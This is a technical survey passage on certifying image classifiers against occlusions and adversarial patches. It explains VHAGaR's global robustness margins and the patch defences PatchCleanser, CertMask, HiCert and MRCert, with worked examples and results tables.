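For a network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 200 neurons and 10 outputs, the sum is 238,800 and the product is about 63 billion. The difference also matters for the theorem, because the sum gives a polynomial bound for networks of any depth, while the product grows exponentially with the number of layers.

With a 5×5 rectangle on a digit, checking this network takes at most 576 × 401 = 230,976 forward passes, or about 55 billion multiplications, which a modern computer can do in seconds. Trying only the 256 grey levels takes fewer passes, so the algorithm's benefit is that it also covers every colour between them.

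The same idea extends to occlusions with more than one unknown. If a colour has separate red, green and blue values, each first-layer neuron switches across a plane in three-dimensional colour space. Two hundred planes create at most about 1.3 million regions, fewer than the 16.8 million colours of an ordinary image. For a rectangle of known colour at real-valued positions, OccRob's formula for partly covered pixels is linear on each of four triangles between neighbouring whole-pixel positions. Within a triangle, each neuron switches across a line, and 200 lines create at most 20,101 regions. A 5×5 rectangle that stays inside a digit image has 2,116 triangles, so there are at most about 43 million regions to test, plus the boundaries between them. The check therefore remains polynomial for binarized networks with real-valued positions, unlike for deep ReLU networks.

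### A 3×2 image worked by hand

Goyal and Dutta illustrate their algorithm with an image of three rows and two columns, whose pixel values are 2 and 3, 13 and 14, and 15 and 16. A 2×2 rectangle covers the lower two rows with colour c. The first neuron has weights 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 and bias 3. The second has weights −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1 and bias 2. Before the sign function, their values are

2 − 3 + (−1 + 1 + 1 + 1)c + 3 = 2c + 2

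−2 + 3 + (−1 + 1 + 1 + 1)c + 2 = 2c + 3

The first neuron switches at c = −1 and the second at c = −1.5.

If the two neurons output p and q, the second layer computes the signs of p + q + 1, −p + q + 2 and −p − q + 1. If those signs are r, s and t, the third layer computes the signs of r − s + t + 1 and r + s + t − 2. If the third layer outputs u and v, the four class scores are u + v, −u + v, u − v and −u − v.

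| | c below −1.5 | c from −1.5 to just below −1 | c from −1 upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | −1, −1 | −1, +1 | +1, +1 |
| Second layer | −1, +1, +1 | +1, +1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 |
| Third layer | +1, −1 | +1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| Class scores | 0, −2, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 0, −2 | 0, −2, 2, 0 |
| Label | third class | first class | third class |

The table in the paper doesn't match these weights. It also lists the first class as the winner below −1.5, and it shows a three-way tie from −1 upwards. In the middle interval, it swaps the outputs of the two first-layer neurons.

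Without the rectangle, the first-layer values are 34 and 35, so both neurons output +1 and the label is the third class. Both switches lie below 0, so no colour from 0 to 255, whole or fractional, changes the label at this placement. The algorithm as printed would still return "non-robust", because it tests the colour c = −1.5, which gives the first class.

The rectangle's only other placement covers the upper two rows. There, each neuron's weights on the covered pixels add up to zero, so the colour has no effect. The first-layer values are 34 and 33 for every c, and the label is again the third class. The network is therefore robust on this image to every uniform 2×2 occlusion with a colour from 0 to 255.

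## VHAGaR: a guarantee for all images above a confidence level

Every check described so far starts from a known image, and its result holds only for that image. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) cuts the average verification time for a set of test images from 13 hours to 5 by verifying similar images together, but its guarantees still don't cover unseen images.

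There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different 28×28 images with 256 grey levels, too many to check in advance. In any useful classifier, an occlusion can change the label of images next to a class boundary, so VHAGaR, a tool by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, looks for a confidence margin above which an occlusion can't change the label of any image.

### The smallest safe margin

For a class c and a number δ above zero, a network is δ-globally robust to an occlusion if

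for every image x with label c and a margin of at least δ, and for every allowed placement, label(x′) = label(x).

A higher δ excludes more images, which makes the property easier to satisfy. The task is to find the smallest δ for which it holds.

A targeted version rules out only changes to one chosen class t when the image is occluded. For example, a developer might accept a classifier mistaking a dog for a cat, but not for a truck. The bound for all changes of class is the largest of the targeted bounds.

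The three-pixel classifier with weights (−2, 3, −2) and bias 2.5 can be solved by hand. The margin for "positive" is the score, and the margin for "negative" is minus the score. A black one-pixel rectangle lowers the score by at most 3 if it covers the middle pixel, and cannot lower it if it covers an outer pixel. Every image that scores above 3 therefore stays positive. The image (0.625, 1, 0.625) scores exactly 3 and drops to 0 when the middle pixel is covered, which counts as negative, so the smallest safe δ is just above 3.

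With a black two-pixel rectangle, the two classes get very different bounds. The occluded image always scores at least 0.5, so every positive image stays positive, however small its margin. Every negative image turns positive, including (1, 0, 1), which has the largest possible margin for a negative image, 1.5. The smallest δ for "negative" is therefore just above 1.5, and the guarantee is vacuously true because no negative image has a margin that large.

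### Two copies of the network in one program

Standard optimisation software doesn't accept "for every image" as a condition, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen instead look for the largest margin at which the occlusion can still change an image's label. The smallest safe δ is one step of the computer's arithmetic above this margin.

VHAGaR encodes the reversed question as a mixed-integer program, a constrained optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program contains two copies of the network, one for an unknown image and one for its occluded version. The solver maximises δ while requiring the first copy to give class c a margin of at least δ and the second to rank class t first. Each target class needs its own program, so checking one digit against all the others takes nine programs. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving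 Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) had already used two copies, but to bound how much the outputs change, which doesn't determine whether the label changes.

Each ReLU gets a variable a that is either 0 or 1. If the neuron's input ẑ lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output z must satisfy

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ ẑ − l(1 − a).

These conditions force z = ẑ when a = 1 and z = 0 when a = 0. In the worst case, the solver's work grows exponentially with the number of binary variables like a, and the second copy of the network doubles that number.

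VHAGaR avoids some of this extra computation by using relations between the two copies. Pixels outside the rectangle are equal in both, and a blackened pixel can't be brighter than the original. A first-layer neuron that receives no covered pixel has the same output in both copies, so the pair needs only one 0-or-1 variable. If all of a neuron's weights on the covered pixels are positive, blackening them can't raise its output. VHAGaR passes these relations on from layer to layer, and solves small optimisation problems for some neurons whose relation is still undetermined. In an example with a 4×4 image and six hidden neurons, blackening one corner pixel removes three of the twelve 0-or-1 variables. The relations hold for every image, so using them never excludes a real counterexample.

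VHAGaR first runs an attack to give the solver a starting value. This attack has to find the image as well, whereas ordinary attacks change a given image until the network mislabels it. VHAGaR takes up to 10,000 images, some from a dataset and some random, with margins spread from low to high. It then uses gradient steps to raise each image's margin while pushing its occluded version into class t. The successful image with the largest margin is a real counterexample, so the solver can ignore all images with smaller margins. VHAGaR also gives the solver hints about which ReLUs are likely to be active, based on states that more than 95% of the successful images share.

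While it runs, the solver keeps a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the largest margin of any counterexample found so far, and the upper bound is the margin above which the solver has ruled out counterexamples. A user can stop the solver at any time. If the bounds are then 9 and 13, every image with a margin above 13 is safe, at least one image with a margin of 9 is not, and it is unknown whether any counterexample has a margin between the two. For one occlusion on a network with 540 neurons, the bounds met after 72 seconds. Without the relations and the attack, they were still far apart after ten minutes.

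### Results for black squares

VHAGaR describes an occlusion as a black square, defined by the row and column of its top-left corner and its side length. Each of these three values can be fixed or range over an interval of whole numbers, so one program can cover many placements. As written, the limits exclude squares that touch the bottom row or the right-hand column, which are 47 of the 576 placements of a 5×5 square on a digit image.

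The main experiment was to find the largest margin an image labelled "2" can have if a black 3×3 square at its centre changes the label to "3". VHAGaR found the exact bound within the three-hour limit. The mixed-integer program without the added relations and attack left a gap of 10.1 between its bounds, and Marabou left a gap of 86.6. Marabou only checks whether a given bound holds, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen had to run it repeatedly with different values of δ.

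The table gives bounds averaged over pairs of classes, as percentages of the largest margin any possible image can reach, with the average time in minutes in brackets. A single percentage means the two bounds agree after rounding. The third column gives, on the same scale, the highest margin of any image in the dataset.

| Network | Neurons | Highest in dataset | 3×3 at (14, 14) | 5×5 at (14, 14) | 9×9 at (14, 14) | 5×5 at (1, 1) | 9×9 at (1, 1) |
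|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 100 | 73% | 36% (5.4) | 60% (1.6) | 72% (0.8) | 0.6–2% (156) | 4% (99) |
| Digits, convolutional | 550 | 30% | 9% (0.9) | 20% (0.4) | 36% (1.2) | 9% (0.8) | 24–25% (0.2) |
| Digits, larger convolutional | 2,077 | 42% | 8% (2.5) | 18–19% (2.4) | 40% (1.1) | 2% (1.8) | 28–29% (1.2) |
| Clothing, convolutional | 550 | 46% | 7% (4.8) | 13% (4.2) | 32–33% (19) | 17% (2.9) | – |
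| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664 | 43% | 9–16% (54) | 16–25% (46) | 31–48% (85) | 15–18% (26) | 24–25% (7.4) |

The smallest network was by far the slowest for squares in the corner. Every first-layer neuron in a fully connected network can change, whereas most in a convolutional network receive no pixel from that corner, so their outputs are equal in both copies. The relations also accounted for most of the speedup for the 3×3 square on the 550-neuron digit network, where VHAGaR took 0.9 minutes with or without the attack. Without the relations or the attack, the program still had bounds of 4% and 24% after three hours.

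Marabou's upper bounds for these occlusions ranged from 148% to 324%. A bound above 100% exceeds the margin of every possible image, so it guarantees nothing. For the 3×3 square on the 550-neuron digit network, Marabou's lower bound is 17%, which is higher than VHAGaR's upper bound of 9%. Both figures are averages, and if they cover the same pairs of digits, one of them must be wrong.

Only one occlusion in the experiments moves. The corner of its 5×5 square can be anywhere in rows and columns 12 to 16, which gives 25 placements. Letting the square move raised the bound from 20% to 37% on the 550-neuron digit network and from 18–19% to 37–38% on the larger network. The runs took 3.3 and 4.9 minutes, whereas 25 separate runs at the speeds in the table would take about 10 and 60 minutes.

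No experiment moved a square across the whole image. A user could check all the placements in groups, because the bound for all placements is the largest of the groups' bounds. Twenty-five groups of at most 25 placements cover a digit image. If each group takes 3.3 minutes, the check would take about an hour and twenty minutes per pair of digits.

### Which images the guarantee covers

VHAGaR considers every possible grid of pixel values, and nearly all of them look like noise. The image that determines δ may therefore be one that no camera would produce. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also tried the occlusions on 70,000 images from each dataset, and the results suggest that this happens often. For the 9×9 square at (14, 14) on the 550-neuron digit network, the highest margin among real digits whose label changed was 9%, compared with 36% over all possible images. For the 5×5 square in the corner,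 the figures were 0% and 9%. The corner of a digit image is almost always black already, so this occlusion can usually change the label only if the image has bright pixels where digits have none.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen reply that they could restrict the property to meaningful images if these had a formal definition, which they generally don't. A guarantee for all images also holds for the meaningful ones, but δ can be so high that no real image reaches it. For the moving square on the 550-neuron network, the average bound is 37%, while the most confident digits in the dataset reach only 30%. On the larger network, the bound is 38% and the most confident digits reach 42%, so the guarantee covers only the most confident digits at best. The share of test images with margins above δ would measure the guarantee's value better than the highest margin does.

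Sampling avoids the problem of meaningless images if the samples are realistic, but its results are not certain. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) estimates how often a network fails and, if the estimate is low enough, certifies the network with a stated level of statistical confidence, though rare failures remain possible.

On the 550-neuron digit network, a 5×5 square at (14, 14) can't turn a "5" into a "4" if the image's margin is above 2, or into a "0" if its margin is above 13. An image labelled "5" with a margin of 6 therefore can't become a "4" but might become a "0", and one forward pass on the occluded image would show whether it does. Under softmax, the usual way to turn scores into probabilities, a margin of 13 among ten classes means a confidence above 99.99%. The most confident digits in the dataset have an average margin of about 11.6 on this network,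 so the guarantee against "0" may not cover any real "5".

Once δ is known, checking a new image against it takes one forward pass, but δ applies to the margin before the occlusion. If a sticker is already on the road sign when the photo is taken, the clean image's margin is unknown, and a high margin for the occluded image doesn't establish how the clean image would be classified. If the rectangle may contain anything, the guarantee can also be applied to the occluded image, because the original is then one of the permitted changes to it. VHAGaR can handle such patches, but δ is higher. For the 5×5 square at (14, 14), the bound rises from 20% to 26–27% on the 550-neuron digit network and from 18–19% to 27–28% on the larger one.

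This kind of check also needs correct code. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that attackers could exploit errors in earlier programs that certify individual outputs against small input changes. They wrote a replacement and proved it correct in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking.

### Work since 2024

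Nessing (2026) presented BLEND, a successor to VHAGaR from the same group, in a September talk titled *Verifying Global Robustness Faster*. BLEND simplifies the two-copy problem, mostly without loosening the bounds. It can also reuse the verification of one network to speed up that of a revised version.

Other groups have focused on small changes to all the inputs rather than occlusion. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* presents TwoSafe, which tries to prove robustness above a given confidence level, measured by softmax probability. TwoSafe directly bounds the difference between the network's runs on the original and changed inputs, which is more precise than bounding each run and subtracting. For changes of up to 0.001 per input, it took 1.4 seconds to prove robustness at 60% confidence for a network with 500 ReLUs and 561 sensor readings as inputs. On an aircraft-collision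 network with 300 ReLUs, it took almost two hours at 70% confidence and ran out of time at 60%.

The TwoSafe paper says earlier global verifiers were limited to tens of neurons, although VHAGaR had handled 2,077 neurons two years earlier. It also notes that a proof guarantees nothing if no input reaches the required confidence. A quick search found inputs that reach it for every network except the aircraft one. VHAGaR's experiments avoid this uncertainty because they also compute the largest margin that any image can reach.

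*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much an output can change instead of checking the label. When the bounds are too loose, its tool, SABRE, splits the problem according to whether a neuron's input is higher in the first copy of the network or in the second. If SABRE shows that no score can change by more than d, the margin can fall by at most 2d, so every image with a margin above 2d keeps its label. This threshold may be far above the smallest safe δ, because the margin falls by 2d only if the two scores each move by d in opposite directions. SABRE would also need new input constraints for occlusion, since it currently lets every input change by up to the same fixed amount.

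## PatchCleanser: blank rectangles used as a defence against patches

Interval bounds, solvers and VHAGaR can all handle rectangles with varying contents, but only on fairly small networks. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) handles large networks and ImageNet photographs by changing the classifier instead of analysing it. It runs an ordinary network on copies of the image in which different rectangles are blank, and uses the predictions to choose a label.

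Blank rectangles, or masks, let a developer account for every possible patch by checking a finite number of masked images. A mask that covers the whole patch removes whatever the attacker put there, so the masked copy of the patched image is identical to the masked copy of the clean one. A developer who knows how the network labels the masked copies of a clean image therefore also knows how it labels the copies of any patched version in which the mask covers the patch. The defence has to pick out those copies without knowing where the patch is.

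### A grid of masks that covers every patch

A 32×32 patch fits into a 224×224 photograph at 37,249 positions. Instead of using a mask for each, PatchCleanser uses larger masks, placed further apart. If patches are at most p pixels wide and the masks start s pixels apart (the stride), the masks need a width of

m = p + s − 1.

To see why, take the last mask that starts at or before the patch's left edge. The patch starts at most s − 1 pixels after that mask's left edge, so it ends within the mask's first s − 1 + p pixels. The last mask in each row is flush with the image's right edge, so it covers any patch that starts after the mask's left edge. The same argument works for heights.

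On a row of six pixels with a two-pixel patch, a stride of 1 requires five masks of width 2. A stride of 2 requires only three masks of width 3, starting at pixels 1, 3 and 4.

The default setting is a 6×6 grid of 36 masks. For a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 photograph, the stride is 33 pixels and each mask is 64×64 pixels, which covers 8% of the image.

### Two rounds of prediction

In the first round, the network labels all 36 masked copies. If all the labels match, as usually happens with a clean image, the defence returns that label.

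If the masked copies get different labels, the defence checks each copy whose label differs from the majority label. It keeps that copy's mask and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If every doubly masked copy gets the same label as the copy being checked, the defence returns that label. If no copy passes this test, it returns the majority label.

In a small example, the image is three white pixels, (1, 1, 1), each mask blacks out one pixel, and the network outputs "positive" unless the middle pixel is mid-grey. A mid-grey patch on the middle pixel changes the output to "negative". Masking either outer pixel leaves the patch in place, so the network outputs "negative" for two of the three masked copies. Masking the middle pixel gives "positive", and adding a second mask doesn't change that, so the defence returns "positive" even though the majority was wrong.

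### The certificate and its proof

PatchCleanser certifies an image if the network classifies the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. A pair can be the same mask twice, so this includes each mask on its own. With 36 masks, there are 36 single masks and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks, which makes 666 forward passes.

Suppose an image passes this check and an attacker then adds a patch. Let M be a mask that covers the patch.

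1. In the first round, the copy masked by M contains no trace of the patch, so it gets the true label. The copies can't all agree on a wrong label.
2. A wrong label can't pass the second round. Whichever mask came first, the defence also tries M as the second mask. This removes the patch and gives the true label, so the copies don't all share the wrong one.
3. The true label passes the second round if M came first. The patch is already gone, and the check on the clean image has covered every pair that includes M.

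The defence can return a label in three ways. If the first round is unanimous, the label is correct by step 1. If a dissenting label passes the second round, it is correct by step 2. The defence returns the majority label only if no dissenting label passes. If the majority label were wrong, M's copy would be among the dissenters and would pass by step 3, so the defence would not return the majority label.

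The check uses pairs of masks, although the attacker has only one patch, because two images that differ in two places can be made identical by placing one patch on each. If two clean images differ only inside two patch-sized rectangles, A and B, copying the second image's contents in A onto the first gives the same picture as copying the first image's contents in B onto the second. A classifier must give that picture a single label. If the originals have different true labels, that label will be wrong for at least one of them, so no defence can protect both.

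### What the certificate says about the network itself

The certificate applies to the defended classifier, which is the network plus the two rounds of masking. It guarantees that this classifier returns the true label for any patch of up to p × p pixels, anywhere in the image. The patch can contain anything, so the guarantee covers plain rectangles of every colour, as well as smaller rectangles and other shapes that fit inside the patch. It can also cover rectangles that don't align with the pixel grid. For example, a 5×5 rectangle placed between pixels touches at most 6×6 pixels, so masks designed for p = 6 cover it.

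The undefended network may still fail. In the three-pixel example, the image passes the check for every pair of masks, yet a grey patch changes the network's label. The network can even fail on a rectangle of the same colour as the masks, because the masks are larger than the patch and are placed only at grid positions. In the six-pixel row, the three masks cover pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6. No mask or pair of masks covers only pixels 2 and 3, so the check never tests the image with just those two pixels blanked out.

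With a stride of 1, the masks have the same size as the patch and occupy every position. The check then includes everything VeriVis would test for a rectangle of the mask's colour. For a 32×32 patch on a photograph, the check would take 694 million forward passes per image.

The check also needs the clean image and its true label, so a developer can run it on test images but not on a new photograph from a car's camera. Xiang and colleagues say they don't aim to give guarantees for individual images in deployment.

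### Results on ImageNet

With a vision transformer (ViT), a network that splits the picture into blocks and relates them to one another, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network. Its certified accuracy for patches covering 2% of the image was 62.1%, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier defence in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 89.1% for patches covering 2.4% of the image, whereas the interval-trained networks of Chiang and colleagues reached about 30%. Part of that gap comes from PatchCleanser's use of a much stronger network, pretrained on ImageNet.

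The results depend on how well the network classifies images with parts missing, so Xiang and colleagues train it with Cutout, which blanks out random squares in the training images. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) instead use Greedy Cutout, which finds the mask that most worsens the network's prediction and then the worst second mask to add to it. This takes 71 forward passes per training image instead of 666, and a version that starts with larger masks takes 26.

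The table gives certified accuracy for the ViT with 36 masks. Saha and colleagues also repeated the original training, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Patch, as share of image | PatchCleanser, original | PatchCleanser, repeated | Greedy Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.4% | 65.2% | 65.6% |
| 2% | 62.1% | 61.2% | 63.1% |
| 3% | 59.0% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| 8% (64×64) | 46.1% | – | – |
| 25% (112×112) | 20.5% | – | – |

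Greedy Cutout helps more with larger patches, and it lowers clean accuracy by a little over one percentage point.

The proof works for any set of masks that covers every permitted patch, so the defence can also handle other patch shapes. Six mask shapes, from long horizontal strips to tall vertical ones, are enough to cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the photograph. On a sample of 500 images, certified accuracy was 49.8% for all these rectangles and 68.2% for 1% squares alone. Removing two separate patches takes two masks, and the certificate requires four. Certified accuracy for two 1% squares was 45.8%.

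Labelling one photograph took 672 milliseconds with 36 masks. The fastest setting took 79 milliseconds, but its larger masks lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation by masking inside the network. The early layers run once, and each of their outputs depends on only a small area of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a limited block of outputs. The defence then masks the early layers' outputs and repeats only the later layers. The fastest versions run at about the speed of an undefended network, and their certified accuracy is more than 18 percentage points above that of earlier fast defences.

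### Traffic signs

Masking is harder on images whose class depends on one small area. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on German traffic signs of 43 classes, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. They used a small convolutional network with 32×32 images, 5×5 patches and 9×9 masks, and a ResNet-50 with 128×128 images, 20×20 patches and 38×38 masks.

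With normally trained networks, the defence certified almost nothing. For the small network, a mask at the border caused errors on about 3% of the signs, but each of the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59%. The central masks can hide the digits, and without them a 30 km/h sign looks like an 80 km/h sign. The defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the sample, because it certifies a sign only if the network classifies all 666 masked versions correctly.

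Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images covered by random pairs of the defence's masks. Half the time, they drew the first mask from the central 4×4 part of the grid. They left the defence and its check unchanged, so the proof still applies.

| | Small network, normal training | Small network, masked training | ResNet-50, normal training | ResNet-50, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
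| Certified accuracy | 1.7% | 53.5% | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Clean accuracy with defence | 93.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Clean accuracy without defence | 97.9% | 97.3% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Accuracy with defence, under attack | 72.8% | 80.9% | 74.6% | 85.7% |

Masked training lowered the defended classifier's clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. Compared with a normally trained network that has no defence, the defended classifiers lost 4.7 and 5.5 points on clean signs.

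The study used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images, which gives a sampling error of about two points either way, and trained each network only once. All the patches were digital. The attack used for the last row of the table targeted the undefended network, so an attack designed with the defence in mind might reduce accuracy further, but it could not push accuracy on these images below the certified figure.

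The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the new training. Saxena and colleagues call the baseline the original PatchCleanser, but its networks were trained without masks, whereas Xiang and colleagues use Cutout. In the ImageNet experiments, Saha and colleagues trained with random pairs of the defence's own masks and got a certified accuracy of 60.5% for 2% patches, compared with 61.2% with Cutout. Cutout might therefore also achieve much of the gain on traffic signs, unless that gain comes from the preference for central masks.

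Training cannot remove the problem entirely. If two speed-limit signs differ only in a digit that two patches can cover, the argument about rectangles A and B applies, so no defence can protect both signs.

### CertMask: one round instead of two

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose dropping the second round. They arrange the masks so that exactly k of them cover any given patch. If all the masked copies agree, the defence returns their label. If they disagree, it returns the label that occurs exactly k times, or the majority label if no label does. For 2% patches on ImageNet, they report a certified accuracy of 75.5%, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser's.

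The number of forward passes CertMask needs grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. But CertMask needs many more masks. For the reported setting of 48×48 masks and k = 6, the paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176. PatchCleanser needs 36 passes for a typical clean image and at most 666 for any image.

The guarantee has a more serious gap. The paper's four theorems concern how many masks are needed to cover every patch k times. They don't show that the rule for choosing a label returns the true one, and a small example shows that it can fail. Take five white pixels, five black one-pixel masks and k = 1. The network answers "negative" if the third pixel is mid-grey and the first is white, and "positive" otherwise. Every masked version of the clean image is "positive", even with several masks at once. A grey patch on the third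 pixel then gives these results:

| Masked pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | positive | negative | positive | negative | negative |

Neither label occurs exactly once, so CertMask returns the majority label, "negative", which is wrong. PatchCleanser returns "positive", because a copy with the first or third pixel masked stays "positive" whichever second mask is applied.

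The 75.5% figure is therefore not a proven lower bound on accuracy under attack. It is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for Minority Reports, an earlier defence that uses single masks and is guaranteed only to detect an attack.

### HiCert: a warning instead of a corrected label

Detecting a harmful patch takes only one round of masks. The defence raises a warning if any masked copy gets a different label from the unmasked image. Suppose every singly masked copy of a clean image gets the true label. If a patch then makes the network misclassify the image, the copy whose mask covers the patch still gets the true label, which triggers the warning.

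This check fails if even one masked copy of the clean image gets a wrong label. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) relax it with HiCert, which also uses the network's confidence. A clean image is certified if every masked copy with a wrong label has a confidence below a threshold τ. In use, HiCert gives a warning if any masked copy's label differs from the image's or its confidence is below τ.

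The proof again uses the mask that covers the patch. Applying it to the clean image and the patched image gives the same masked copy. If the classifier gives that copy the true label, this differs from the wrong label it gives the patched image. If it gives the copy a wrong label, its confidence is below τ. The system warns in either case.

On ImageNet with 32×32 patches, the network classified 82.5% of clean photographs correctly. The simple check certified 69.3%, and HiCert, with τ = 0.8, certified 82.0%, which is nearly every photograph the network classified correctly. On traffic signs, the simple check certified 74.3% and HiCert 91.7%. These figures can't be compared with the 60.0% of Saxena and colleagues, because their defence has to return the true label and can't just give a warning.

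However, HiCert also raises more false alarms. It warned about 48.6% of the clean ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly, up from 16.0% with the simple check. The share of photographs that were correctly classified, certified and free of warnings fell from 69.3% to 42.4%. With τ = 1, the method would certify every image and warn about every image, so certified accuracy means little here without the false-alarm rate.

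A certificate for a clean image guarantees that no patched version of it will be mislabelled without a warning. But whoever receives a new image doesn't know whether its clean original had a certificate. If it didn't, a patched version may be mislabelled without a warning, so the absence of a warning doesn't prove that the label is right.

### MRCert: certificates for images that may already contain a patch

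Running PatchCleanser's check on an incoming image, with the network's own label in place of the unknown true one, can't work for the images that matter most, those with a patch that fools the network. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that if the clean image passes the check, no such patched version can pass it, because the mask that covers the patch restores the original label, which disagrees with the network's label for the patched image.

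Their own method, MRCert, issues a certificate in either of two situations:

- The network's label for the incoming image stays the same under every combination of three masks.
- There is one mask after which the label stays the same, whichever three further masks the defence adds.

The second condition covers images that already contain a patch, which the first mask can remove. In both cases, the defence would return the same label for every image that differs from the incoming one by a single patch. If the incoming image has one patch, its clean original is among those images, so the certificate shows that the patch hasn't changed the defence's answer.

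A developer can also find out in advance which clean images will keep this protection. If a clean image keeps its label under every combination of four masks, each of its patched versions will get both the original label and a certificate. This test is demanding because four 64×64 masks can hide almost a third of a photograph. The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs with each guarantee, using the PatchCURE network for both methods.

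| Guarantee for every patched version | 16×16 patch | 32×32 patch |
|---|---|---|
| True label (PatchCURE) | 63.5% | 53.4% |
| True label (MRCert) | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| True label and a certificate (MRCert) | 38.7% | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 photographs with 32×32 patches, and the undefended network misclassified all of them. MRCert returned the true label for 49.0% and added a certificate for 24.8%. PatchCURE returned the true label for 62.2% but couldn't certify any. Checking the 50,000 validation photographs with MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card, about 2.5 seconds each.

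These certificates assume that the incoming image contains at most one patch, no larger than the masks are designed to handle. They also don't guarantee that the label is correct. If the network consistently mistakes a clean 80 km/h sign for a 30 km/h sign, MRCert can certify "30 km/h" for it, with or without a patch.
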